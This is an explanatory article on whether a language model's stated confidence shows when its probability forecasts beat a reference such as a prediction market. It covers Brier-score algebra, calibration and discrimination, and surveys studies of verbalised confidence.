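# Does a language model's stated confidence show when it beats a reference forecast?

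## What does it mean for a model to know when it beats a reference forecast?

Large language models can forecast events. A user describes a question in ordinary text and the model returns a probability. Prediction markets, panels of forecasters and statistical models often provide a probability for the same question, since they cover elections, economic data, football matches and much else. A prediction that is available without the language model is called a reference forecast. Someone who has one must decide, for each question, whether to replace it with the model's forecast, use the model's forecast to adjust it, or ignore the model's forecast. Models can also state how sure they are, and people may be inclined to decide on that basis alone.

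Suppose a prediction market gives a 70% chance that the US Federal Reserve will cut interest rates at its next meeting, and a language model gives 55%. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) introduces the problem with this pair of numbers. If the model's answer also includes the words "80% confident", a forecasting desk has three percentages for the same meeting.

The 70% is what the desk would publish if it had no model. The 55% is the model's estimate of the same quantity. The two differ by 15 points, but the gap doesn't show which is wrong. The 80% is harder to interpret. It may mean that 55% is probably close to the best estimate anyone could make, or that the reasoning behind it is fairly solid. It can't be the chance that a cut happens, or the chance that the model's slight lean towards a cut proves right, because the model has just put both at 55%. The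 desk would most like it to mean an 80% chance that 55% will score better than 70%, but nobody asked the model for that probability.

### Event probability and stated confidence

The 55% is an event probability, the probability a model gives to the event itself. The 80% is stated confidence, a number or phrase a model gives to describe how sure it is of its answer or forecast. Researchers also call this verbalised confidence.

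Because some events involve chance, a forecaster can be unsure of an outcome but sure of its probability. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the randomness in an event, which no amount of knowledge removes, from a forecaster's ignorance about it. A mathematics problem involves only ignorance, so a perfect solver would always answer with full confidence. A perfect forecaster of a fair coin would give heads a 50% chance and have no doubt about that probability.

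Dai and colleagues represent doubt about a probability with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 0.6, so both produce a forecast of 60%. But the first has a standard deviation of 0.20 and the second one of about 0.07, so learning that the right figure was 45% would surprise the second forecaster but not the first. Once the outcome is known, both forecasts receive the same score. A single outcome therefore cannot show which forecaster's degree of doubt was appropriate, which is part of why stated confidence is hard to check.

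*ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires US intelligence analysts to explain both how likely an event is and how much confidence they have in the basis for that judgment. Some forecasting studies also ask models for likelihood and confidence separately. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collects probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, plus an overall confidence between 0 and 1. It does not treat this confidence as the probability that the chosen result is correct.

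Many other studies use the word "confidence" for the event probability. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, has models predict yes or no and then give a number from 0 to 100 for their confidence that the answer is "yes". A model that is nearly certain an event will not happen should then report something like 3, which could be misread as very low confidence in its prediction. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, describe event probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 as expressing different confidence. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) pairs a yes-or-no prediction with a likelihood rating from 1 to 10 and labels the rating verbalised confidence. In the rate-cut case, a study using any of these designs would record the 55% as "confidence" and would not collect the 80%.

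The habit of asking for a single confidence rating comes from work on questions with known answers, where it does little harm. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) defines verbalised confidence as a number or an expression of uncertainty that a model gives along with an answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model is given a multiple-choice question and its own earlier answer, and rates how likely that answer is to be correct, in ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The answer is already right or wrong, so the only uncertainty is the model's own, and one number can express it. A forecast needs one number for the uncertainty of the event and another for the model's uncertainty about its forecast. A study of "confidence" in forecasting may have elicited either, so it is worth checking the prompt before relying on the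 results.

### Scoring the two forecasts

The usual yardstick for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over questions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast for question $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A permanent forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, and the worst possible score is 1. For the rate decision there is one question and two possible results:

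| Outcome | Market's loss (forecast 0.70) | Model's loss (forecast 0.55) | Model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | 0.0900 | 0.2025 | −0.1125 |
| No cut | 0.4900 | 0.3025 | +0.1875 |

The model's loss, in the third column, depends only on its own forecast and the outcome. If the cut comes, this loss is 0.2025. The model's advantage is the reference forecast's loss minus the model's loss, so it is positive when the model did better. The model wins a question when its loss is lower than the reference's by any margin. Here, it wins if there is no cut and loses if there is one.

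This rules out the most useful reading of the 80%. The model's own forecast puts the chance of no cut at 45%, so it cannot coherently claim an 80% chance of beating the market. The same forecast still implies that the desk should prefer the model, because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. The average of the two advantages in the table is +0.0225 when weighted by the model's probabilities and −0.0225 when weighted by the market's. Each source is therefore better than the other by the same amount when judged by its own probabilities, and the desk needs evidence from outside the two forecasts to choose between them.

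Over a long run of questions, a model can also beat the reference most of the time and still have a negative average advantage. Suppose a market correctly prices each of a series of events at 90%, and a model gives each of them 99%. The model wins nine times in ten, by 0.0099 each time, and loses one time in ten, by 0.1701. Its average advantage is about −0.008, so a desk that adopted the model because it won more often would make its forecasts worse.

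Tiwari and colleagues call the average advantage "replacement advantage" because it measures what the desk would gain by replacing the reference with the model. They distinguish it from combination value, which is the reduction in loss from the best linear adjustment of the reference towards or away from the model's forecast. Combination value can be positive even when the model is worse than the reference on its own.

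### What the model has to beat

Advantage depends on the reference as much as on the model, and references differ a great deal in strength.

A rate decision has several reference forecasts. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, compare three: contracts on Kalshi, a federally regulated US prediction market; fed funds futures, an older kind of contract tied to the Federal Reserve's policy rate; and the New York Fed's survey of market expectations, an expert consensus. A Kalshi contract pays one dollar if the stated outcome occurs and nothing otherwise, so traders read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. Strictly, this is a risk-neutral probability, which can include a premium for bearing risk. According to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), the correction a price needs also varies with the subject, the time left until the outcome and the size of the trades.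 The 70% in the opening case may therefore need adjusting before anyone compares a model with it.

Where no market exists, a forecasting platform such as Metaculus may have probabilities from many forecasters, and the desk can use their median. For quantities with a long numerical record, a time-series model can provide the reference forecast. Tiwari and colleagues build such a reference by averaging the event probabilities from several standard methods. The simplest method, persistence, carries the latest value forward.

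The base rate, the share of similar events that happened, is the crudest reference forecast. If the Federal Reserve had cut rates at 30% of its past meetings, the base-rate forecast would be 30% for this meeting and every other one. When events happen with frequency $r$, a constant forecast of $r$ has a Brier score of $r(1-r)$. That gives 0.24 if 40% of the events happen, and 0.0475 if only 5% do. On the second set of questions, a score of 0.05, which sounds excellent, is slightly worse than the score from forecasting 5% every time without reading the questions. Li and colleagues make this point when explaining why they report models' scores next to the base rate. A model that beats the base rate has extracted something from the content of the questions. This is a real but modest achievement, since knowing that an incumbent is popular or that inflation is falling may be enough.

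The price in a liquid market, one with many active traders and a lot of money at stake, already reflects public information. A trader who notices that a price is too low can profit by buying, which pushes the price up. To beat the price, a model has to find information that traders have missed or weigh the shared information better than they do. A model that has read the same news as everyone else can beat the base rate comfortably and still add no information beyond the market price.

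A market's prices are hard to beat because of the trading behind them. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compares Kalshi's prices with poll-based forecasts of the 2024 US elections. The prices were more accurate in the presidential race and across nineteen Senate races, though the presidential race alone is thin evidence because it scores a month of daily forecasts against a single result. In 24 House districts, where the contracts drew less than $250,000 in total, the model from the polling website FiveThirtyEight was more accurate. Schröder and colleagues describe bookmakers' odds as another reference that is hard to beat. A report that a model "beats the baseline" therefore means little unless the reader knows which baseline was used and how much money or effort went into it.

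### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the desk has a long record of stated confidence and wants to know whether the numbers are useful. It can test for two properties, and a signal can have either without the other.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. Researchers usually summarise the failure of calibration as expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the questions into bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of successes, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

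$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{success rate}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

Discrimination is how well a signal ranks successes above failures. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher signal than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

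A model could make 100 yes-or-no predictions, get 60 right, and state 60% confidence in every one. Its confidence matches its success rate, so the ECE is 0. But its confidence is the same for right and wrong predictions, so the AUC is 0.5 and the desk can't use the stated confidence to tell which predictions to trust.

In another version, the model gives 95% confidence to the 60 predictions that turn out right and 85% to the 40 that turn out wrong. The AUC is 1, because every right prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one. Calibration is very poor, with a gap of 0.05 in the upper bin and 0.85 in the lower one, for an ECE of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. For a desk that has to choose case by case, this signal is still much better than a constant 60%, which can't separate right predictions from wrong ones. After enough resolved questions, the desk can learn to use the predictions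 marked 95% and ignore those marked 85%.

Both measures depend on what counts as a success. For an event probability, a success is the event happening, and for confidence in an answer, it is the answer being correct. For the desk's purpose, it is a win over the reference forecast, which is the target Tiwari and colleagues use for AUC. Stated confidence could have an AUC well above 0.5 for correct answers but exactly 0.5 for wins, because the questions that are easy for the model may also be easy for the reference.

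The model's "80% confident" could be informative in two ways. Stated confidence could track the model's own error, so that its loss is lower on questions where it states higher confidence. It could also track the model's advantage, so that higher confidence marks the questions on which the model improves on the reference. If confidence tracks error, 55% is probably one of the model's better forecasts. But the market might also be at its best on those questions, so the desk would need to know that confidence tracks advantage before using the 80% as a reason to move away from 70%.

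## Why can confidence track a model's error and still miss its advantage?

Even a perfect forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.25 on a coin toss, but close to zero on average on a near-certain event. If a model states low confidence about the toss and high confidence about the near-certain event, its error will be lower where its confidence is higher, but so will other forecasters' error. Stated confidence can therefore track a model's error just because some questions are easier for every forecaster, and it may not track the model's advantage over the reference forecast.

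### Difficulty drops out of the comparison

Let $q$ be the true probability of the event, $f$ the model's forecast and $g$ the reference forecast. Nobody ever observes $q$, but the argument doesn't need its value. With probability $q$ the event happens and the model loses $(1-f)^2$; otherwise it loses $f^2$. Its expected loss is

$$q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2 \;=\; q - 2qf + f^2 \;=\; q(1-q) + (f-q)^2.$$

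The first term, $q(1-q)$, is the loss of a forecaster who knows the true probability. It measures difficulty, which peaks at 0.25 for an even chance and falls to zero for a certainty. The second term is the price of the model's own mistake about the probability. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, uses this formula to compare contestants in forecasting tournaments and points out that the first term is the same for all of them. The reference's expected loss is $q(1-q) + (g-q)^2$, so subtracting the model's loss from it leaves

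$$\text{expected advantage} = (g-q)^2 - (f-q)^2.$$

The difficulty of the events cancels when we subtract one forecast's score from another's on the same events. This also happens under other scoring rules, including the logarithmic score. In *Evaluating probability forecasts*, Lai, Gross and Shen (2011) prove that, for a class of losses, the part that depends only on the true probability drops out of such comparisons.

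Two questions with invented probabilities show what this does to a confidence rating. The losses follow by arithmetic from the formulas above.

| | True probability | Model | Reference | Model's expected loss | Reference's expected loss | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.0479 | 0.0475 | −0.0004 |
| Question 2 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.2404 | 0.2625 | +0.0221 |

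Suppose the model states 90% confidence in its forecast on Question 1 and 60% on Question 2. These confidence levels correctly reflect its own error, since its expected loss is five times as high on Question 2. But they rank the two questions in the wrong order for its advantage over the reference forecast. A desk that used the model only when its confidence exceeded 75% would accept a slightly worse forecast than the reference on Question 1 and miss a better one on Question 2.

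The model misses the true probability by two points on both questions, so it forecasts both equally well. The whole gap between 0.0479 and 0.2404 comes from difficulty. This is typical of the Brier score, because errors in a probability add little to the loss. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) notes that missing the true probability by ten points adds only 0.01 to the expected loss, whereas difficulty alone can change it by up to 0.25. A study that correlates stated confidence with the model's loss will mostly measure difficulty unless it controls for it.

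The algebra still allows confidence and advantage to be related in practice. If a market makes its largest mistakes on hard questions, low confidence may mark the questions where a model can help. But if the model's mistakes grow faster than the market's as questions get harder, high confidence will mark the questions where it can help. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't determine how strong the relationship is or which direction it runs.

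The problem disappears when the reference is a constant forecast of 50%. That forecast has a loss of 0.25 on every question, so the model's expected advantage over it is 0.25 minus the model's own expected loss. Any signal that ranks the model's errors correctly therefore ranks its advantages correctly too. On the two questions above, the advantages would be 0.2021 and 0.0096, in the order that stated confidence suggests. A confidence rating can thus look like an excellent guide to the model's advantage over a constant 50% forecast but fail against a market.

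### How much of stated confidence is shared difficulty?

Experiments on questions with known answers suggest that much of a model's confidence reflects judgements that other models share. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compares two ways of predicting whether a model will answer correctly. One asks that model a yes-or-no confidence question 20 times and takes the share of yeses. The other averages single judgements from 20 models. Across six benchmarks, the 20-model average was the better predictor in all but one case, where the two were nearly level. If a model's confidence drew mainly on knowledge of its own strengths, other models' judgements should not predict its mistakes better than its own do.

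*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. When shown only the question, each model predicted the other's correctness about as well as its own. When the answer was also visible, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, which the paper attributes to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers. Neither experiment used forecasts of future events or compared a model with a market. The results therefore support the premise that confidence reflects how hard a question is for both a model and its rival, but they don't test whether confidence misses the model's advantage as a result.

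There is evidence that different models' forecasting losses, at least, move together. Li and colleagues compared six models' squared errors event by event and found a mean correlation of 0.62 on events after the training cutoff used in their study, up from 0.42 on earlier ones. The subject of the question also mattered more than the choice among the stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports, while the largest difference between any two Claude models they paired on the same later questions was 0.009. Shared difficulty may not explain all of the correlation, because two models that give identical forecasts have identical losses on every event, and Li and colleagues observe that the Claude models converge on similar hedged predictions. They also collected no market prices, so their data can't show whether market forecasts are less accurate on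 the same events.

### The same problem in handing work to a second system

The same difficulty arises in classifier cascades, where a classifier that uses little compute handles each input first and passes some on to one that uses more. The first classifier usually passes on the inputs where its confidence is low. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the rule that minimises errors for a given amount of compute, and this rule depends on both classifiers. An input should go to the second classifier when that classifier's chance of being right exceeds the first one's by more than a margin set by the compute needed to run it.

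They then work out when the first classifier's confidence is enough to decide which inputs to pass to the second. Sorting inputs by the first classifier's chance of being right must give the same order as sorting them by the difference between the two classifiers' chances. That holds if the second classifier is equally reliable on every input, much as the constant 50% forecast has the same loss on every question. It can fail if the second classifier is a specialist, because some low-confidence inputs fall outside its specialty, where it does even worse than the first. It can also fail if some labels are random, because both classifiers are at chance on those inputs and passing them on doesn't improve accuracy.

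Both failures can occur in forecasting. The uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, $q(1-q)$, plays the same part as random labels. Markets also forecast some questions better than others, as Kalshi's better performance in the presidential race than in thinly traded House districts suggests. A model equally confident in its forecasts for both kinds of race would have a much weaker market forecast to beat in the House districts.

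*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) shows that, for a given model and a limit on how many cases people can take, the best policy for dividing cases between them applies a threshold to the difference between model error and human error on each case. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) tested a simpler policy on images, using only the algorithm's own uncertainty to decide which ones people should examine. This did better than leaving all the work to either the algorithm or the people, but predicting both kinds of error did better still. A model's own confidence can therefore have some value when the other party's errors follow a different pattern. However, a market's errors may follow a pattern that the model's confidence doesn't reflect at all.

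### Winning is different from gaining

So far the target has been expected advantage, but a study of confidence may instead count wins. Once two forecasts are on the table, only two values of the advantage are possible, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't, as *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) sets out for scoring rules in general. For the Brier score, with $y$ equal to 1 or 0, the advantage is

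$$(g-y)^2 - (f-y)^2 = (g-f)(g+f-2y).$$

If the model's forecast $f$ is above the reference forecast $g$, the model beats the reference exactly when the event happens. If $f$ is below $g$, the model beats the reference exactly when the event doesn't happen. If the event's true probability is $q$, the model's chance of winning is therefore $q$ in the first case and $1-q$ in the second. Within each case, the distance between $f$ and $q$ doesn't affect that chance.

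Replacing $y$ with $q$ in the formula shows that the model's expected advantage is positive whenever its forecast is closer than the reference forecast to the true probability. In the rate-cut case, with the market at 70% and the model at 55%, this means any true probability below 62.5%. Suppose the true chance of a cut is 58%. The model is then off by 3 points and the market by 12, so the model's expected advantage is 0.0135. It will still lose 58% of the time, since it loses whenever the cut comes.

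If the model's own 55% is correct, it also gains on average while losing more often than it wins. The same is true of any model that corrects an overconfident market. It moves the forecast towards 50%, so it scores slightly worse than the market when the favourite wins, but better by a larger margin when the favourite loses.

A signal can therefore score well on a test that counts wins and still pick out the questions where the model is worse than the market. In an invented example, the market gives 90% on every question, and the questions fall into two equal groups. The first group repeats the earlier case in which the market is right and the model gives 99%. In the second, the true probability is 80% and the model gives exactly that. The model wins 90% of the questions in the first group and 20% in the second, so a signal that is high for the first group and low for the second has a high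 AUC for wins, about 0.85. But the model's expected advantage is −0.0081 in the first group and +0.01 in the second. A desk that followed the signal would use the model only in the first group, where it is expected to do worse than the market.

Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that ranking questions by the probability of winning is not generally the best way to rank them by expected gain. They measure wins and gains separately, and their results for wins are evidence on whether confidence picks out the right questions.

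Rewarding wins also changes what an honest forecaster should report. A model that puts a rate cut at 55% and is rewarded only for beating a market at 70% should answer 71%. That answer wins if the cut comes, which is slightly more likely than not by the model's estimate. But by the same estimate, the market is already too high, and answering 71% has a negative expected advantage of about −0.003. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes the same distortion in winner-take-all contests, which can encourage people to take big risks instead of reporting their beliefs. MacKay was leading his department's World Cup contest with a few matches left when he shifted to more cautious probabilities to protect his position. His new probabilities were almost exactly the bookmakers', which the colleague in second place had been submitting all along.

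### Why the advantage over a good market is small

Averaged over many questions, advantage has two possible sources. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, separate them with a standard breakdown of the Brier score known as the Murphy decomposition. It groups forecasts of similar size into bins and writes the average score as

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{reliability} - \text{resolution}.$$

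Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate. Reliability is the average squared gap between each bin's forecast and its event frequency. Despite the name, lower is better, and perfect calibration gives zero. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's event frequency and the overall base rate, and it rises as the forecasts better separate likely events from unlikely ones.

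Model and market face the same events, so uncertainty cancels and the average advantage becomes

$$(\text{resolution}_{\text{model}} - \text{resolution}_{\text{market}}) + (\text{reliability}_{\text{market}} - \text{reliability}_{\text{model}}).$$

The first bracket is the resolution gain and the second is the reliability gap. Suppose half of a set of events have a true probability of 80% and half of 20%, and a market prices them at 70% and 30%. The market's resolution is 0.09, the highest possible for these events, but its reliability term is 0.01. A model that gives 80% and 20% gains 0.01, all from the reliability gap. The desk could have made the same gain without a language model by moving the market's prices further from 50% to fit past results. A resolution gain, by contrast, requires information that the prices don't contain.

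If the market is already well calibrated, its reliability term is close to zero, so the model can gain little over it through better calibration. The model must then distinguish likely events from unlikely ones better than the market does, by enough to offset its own miscalibration. A liquid market is hard to beat because it tends to have both good calibration and high resolution. Calibration alone isn't enough, since a base-rate forecast is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

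Under the earlier formula for expected advantage, even a perfect model, with $f = q$ on every question, can gain only the average of $(g-q)^2$, the market's own squared error. If the market is typically ten percentage points from $q$, that average is 0.01. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest that the advantage over such a market will be roughly 0.01 to 0.03. The top of that range looks high, because a perfect model could reach it only if the market were typically about 17 points off. They based the range on their judgement of theory and published scores, and the leaderboard in their paper is a simulation, so neither measures what a real model achieves. When Tiwari and colleagues blended four models' forecasts with Polymarket prices, the improvement over the calibrated price was about 0.0004, with a confidence interval that included zero. Those were open models without news or search, and stronger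 systems may do better.

Gains this small are hard to see in individual outcomes. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that the variance of the advantage on one question is $4q(1-q)(g-f)^2$. The question's difficulty, $q(1-q)$, cancels out of the average advantage but still adds noise to individual results. On Question 2 in the table above, the advantage has an expected value of 0.0221 and a standard deviation of about 0.13. For forecasts that typically differ from the market's by 15 points, they calculate that a desk needs about 350 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 0.02, and about 1,400 for an advantage of 0.01.

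This can also make a plot of confidence against advantage misleading. For a given gap between the two forecasts, the model beats or trails the reference by more on hard questions. Confidence that tracks difficulty will then predict the size of the model's advantage or disadvantage, but not which of the two it is.

### What a useful confidence report would contain

A better measure of the model's uncertainty would not be enough to predict its advantage over the reference. Suppose the model reports a range of plausible values for the true probability, centred on its forecast $f$ with variance $s^2$. Under that distribution, the expected squared error in the probability is $s^2$ for the model and $(g-f)^2 + s^2$ for the reference. The $s^2$ terms cancel, just as difficulty did, leaving an expected advantage of $(g-f)^2$. For the rate cut, this is 0.0225 whether the model reports 55% as a rough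 guess or a precise estimate. If the model takes no account of the evidence behind the market's price, the advantage it calculates will always be positive when it disagrees with the market, and will grow with the size of the disagreement.

The desk needs to compare the model's error with the market's. Suppose the model's forecasts are typically five points from the truth on two questions, and its stated confidence reflects this accurately. If a heavily traded market is typically two points off on the first question, the model's expected advantage, measured as the market's squared error minus the model's, is $0.0004 - 0.0025 = -0.0021$. If a thin market is typically 15 points off on the second, the advantage is $0.0225 - 0.0025 = +0.02$. The model's confidence is the same on both questions, but the desk should use the market's forecast on the first and the model's on the second.

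A model's stated confidence can predict its advantage only if it includes information about the reference's error, such as how many people have traded or whether important news has arrived since the last trade. A model given only the question has little basis for estimating that error. If it is also given the price, it could estimate how far each forecast is from the true probability. Those two estimates would be more useful to the desk than a single percentage for the model's confidence, or even for its chance of beating the reference.

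## How well does stated confidence track correctness on questions with known answers?

Most experiments on stated confidence use trivia, mathematics, coding or exam questions, because researchers can mark the answers at once. These questions have no reference forecast, so the experiments test only whether a model's confidence tracks its own errors. Most models state higher confidence in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but their confidence is too high overall.

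### Ways of asking

The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100 in the same reply. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) asks for the answer alone and then, in a separate self-evaluation prompt, for the probability that it is correct. Other prompts replace the number with verbal classes, such as the ten in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. In the "top-k" format, the model lists its k best guesses with a probability for each, and researchers use the highest probability.

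Two other signals of confidence, token probability and sample agreement, don't require the model to report anything. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token for the chosen option can measure the model's confidence. Sample agreement is the share of repeated attempts at a question that give the same answer. For free-form answers, researchers often use semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Many commercial services don't provide token probabilities, and repeated sampling takes more computation, so asking the model to state its confidence as a number is often the most practical choice.

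Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, compared these signals on four text-classification datasets with the open model Qwen3-32B:

| Signal | AUC for correctness | ECE | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
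| Average of four stated numbers | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Agreement among four samples | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| Random number | 0.482 | 0.223 | 1.0 |

Stated confidence ranked answers slightly better than token probability or sample agreement did, but its calibration error was slightly higher than that of a random number.

The ranking of the methods varies between studies. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the stated confidence of two models on 100 trivia questions, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. But the models made only nine and eight errors, so a few different answers could have changed these figures a lot. All the samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of the nine errors and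 two of the eight, so sample agreement can miss errors that a model makes consistently. Rewording the confidence question without changing its meaning moved stated confidence for the same answers by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, which would have reversed 4% to 9% of decisions for a user who accepted answers above 0.8.

### Early claims and later corrections

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) fine-tuned (further trained) a model to state its confidence, using arithmetic answers paired with target probabilities. In a version that used words instead of numbers, arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than labels running from "lowest" to "highest". The model evidently learned what the labels stood for from the training examples and relied little on their ordinary meanings. Later work has confirmed that training can improve calibration but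 has also found cases where discrimination gets worse.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that chat models might not need such training. They tested models tuned with human feedback, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, on three sets of questions. Stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the token probabilities the models assigned to their answers, often with about half the ECE. Asking for a number is also more convenient, but a user can calibrate token probabilities too, by rescaling them on questions with known answers. Rescaling doesn't change how token probabilities rank answers, and more recent experiments show that they often rank answers better than stated confidence does.

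Xiong and colleagues (2024) reported overconfidence and incoherence in models' stated confidence. For example, a model might give one answer with 100% confidence and, when asked again, a different answer with 95% (cited in Podolak and Verma, 2025, *Read Your Own Mind*). Xiong and colleagues also found that the top-k format did better than other ways of asking, and Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same in their comparison. Newer models are still overconfident, though researchers now know more about why.

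### Overconfident but better than chance

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. The AUC for correct answers ranged from 0.74 for Qwen3-30B to 0.88 for GPT-5.2. Qwen3-30B also had the highest ECE, at 0.17, and GPT-5.2 the lowest, at 0.08. By these measures, a strong recent model's confidence is quite informative about whether its answer is right.

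The models above gave their confidence after answering. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked for confidence before the attempt, using 1,140 Python programming tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They did not let models reason first, because a model could then have solved the task before reporting its confidence. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most had an AUC above 0.5. Within the GPT and Llama families, more capable models were no less overconfident and had no higher AUC. More capable Claude models did better on both measures, but most Claude models still had a lower AUC than several GPT and Llama models.

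Barkan and colleagues then tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. The model gained one dollar if it succeeded and lost one dollar if it failed. They picked a set of tasks of which the model could solve about half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The model could see its earlier attempts and their results. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit was roughly zero.

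Sonnet 3.5's AUC did not improve, so its confidence had not become better at separating the tasks it could solve from those it could not. Its stated chances of success remained too high, but it had begun to accept tasks only at a higher stated chance than before. A forecasting desk could make the same correction by raising its own threshold, provided that the model's confidence ranks the cases well enough.

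More information about a task did not reliably improve the models' confidence estimates. In a third experiment, ten models worked through the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified and estimated their chance of success after every step. Only four had a significantly higher AUC at the end than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and reasoning models did no better than the others. The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for later ones.

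### Correctness or commitment?

Even when stated confidence ranks answers better than chance, it may not be mainly an estimate of correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in two stages. A model first answered a question and, in a separate step, rated its confidence on a ten-class scale or from 0 to 100, with no mention of abstention. The model then saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain and say "I don't know".

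For four models without extended reasoning, Kumaran compared these ratings with token probabilities calibrated on separate questions. Across a set of factual questions and a harder exam benchmark, the token probabilities had AUCs for correctness of 0.62 to 0.80. The ratings did worse, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.65 for the verbal classes and 0.51 to 0.68 for the numbers. These figures are well below those from Dai and Wang, perhaps partly because the questions were harder for the models, which answered 29% to 65% correctly.

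The ratings were better at predicting whether the model would commit than whether its answer was correct. The AUC for the later decision exceeded the AUC for correctness by a median of 0.13 for the verbal classes and 0.018 for token probabilities.

Kumaran then put all the signals into the same regressions to measure how much of the total predictive fit only that signal could account for. For correctness, token probabilities uniquely accounted for 42% to 87% of the fit, while the verbal ratings uniquely accounted for a median of about 2%. For the decision to commit or abstain, the stronger verbal rating uniquely accounted for a median of 34% and token probabilities for 11%. A median of 45% was shared among the signals. Asking these models for their confidence would therefore have added very little to what token probabilities already showed about whether their answers were correct.

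The verbal-class rating seems to carry information about whether the model will answer or abstain, beyond what it carries about correctness. Kumaran removed the part of the rating that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision with a median AUC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median AUC of 0.49. This counts against a simpler explanation, in which the rating is just a noisy estimate of correctness and the model abstains whenever the estimate falls below some threshold. The rating would then still predict abstention better than correctness, but the remainder would be noise. When Kumaran instead removed from token probabilities what the verbal rating could predict, the remainder had a median AUC of 0.69 for correctness.

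The test uses token probabilities as a proxy for the model's evidence about its answer. This is reasonable for the four models above, but less so for models that reason at length, because much of their uncertainty may appear in the reasoning and be gone by the final token. Verbal confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make for reasoning models. It still predicted commitment better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and benchmark. The link between verbal confidence and commitment therefore seems to hold across both kinds of model, but token probabilities don't seem to be a better predictor of correctness in general.

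*Causal Evidence* found that verbal confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models studied, even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also changed the internal activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Pushing these towards a high-confidence pattern made the model abstain less, and pushing them the other way made it abstain more. Confidence therefore affects whether the model answers, but this doesn't make it an accurate guide to correctness.

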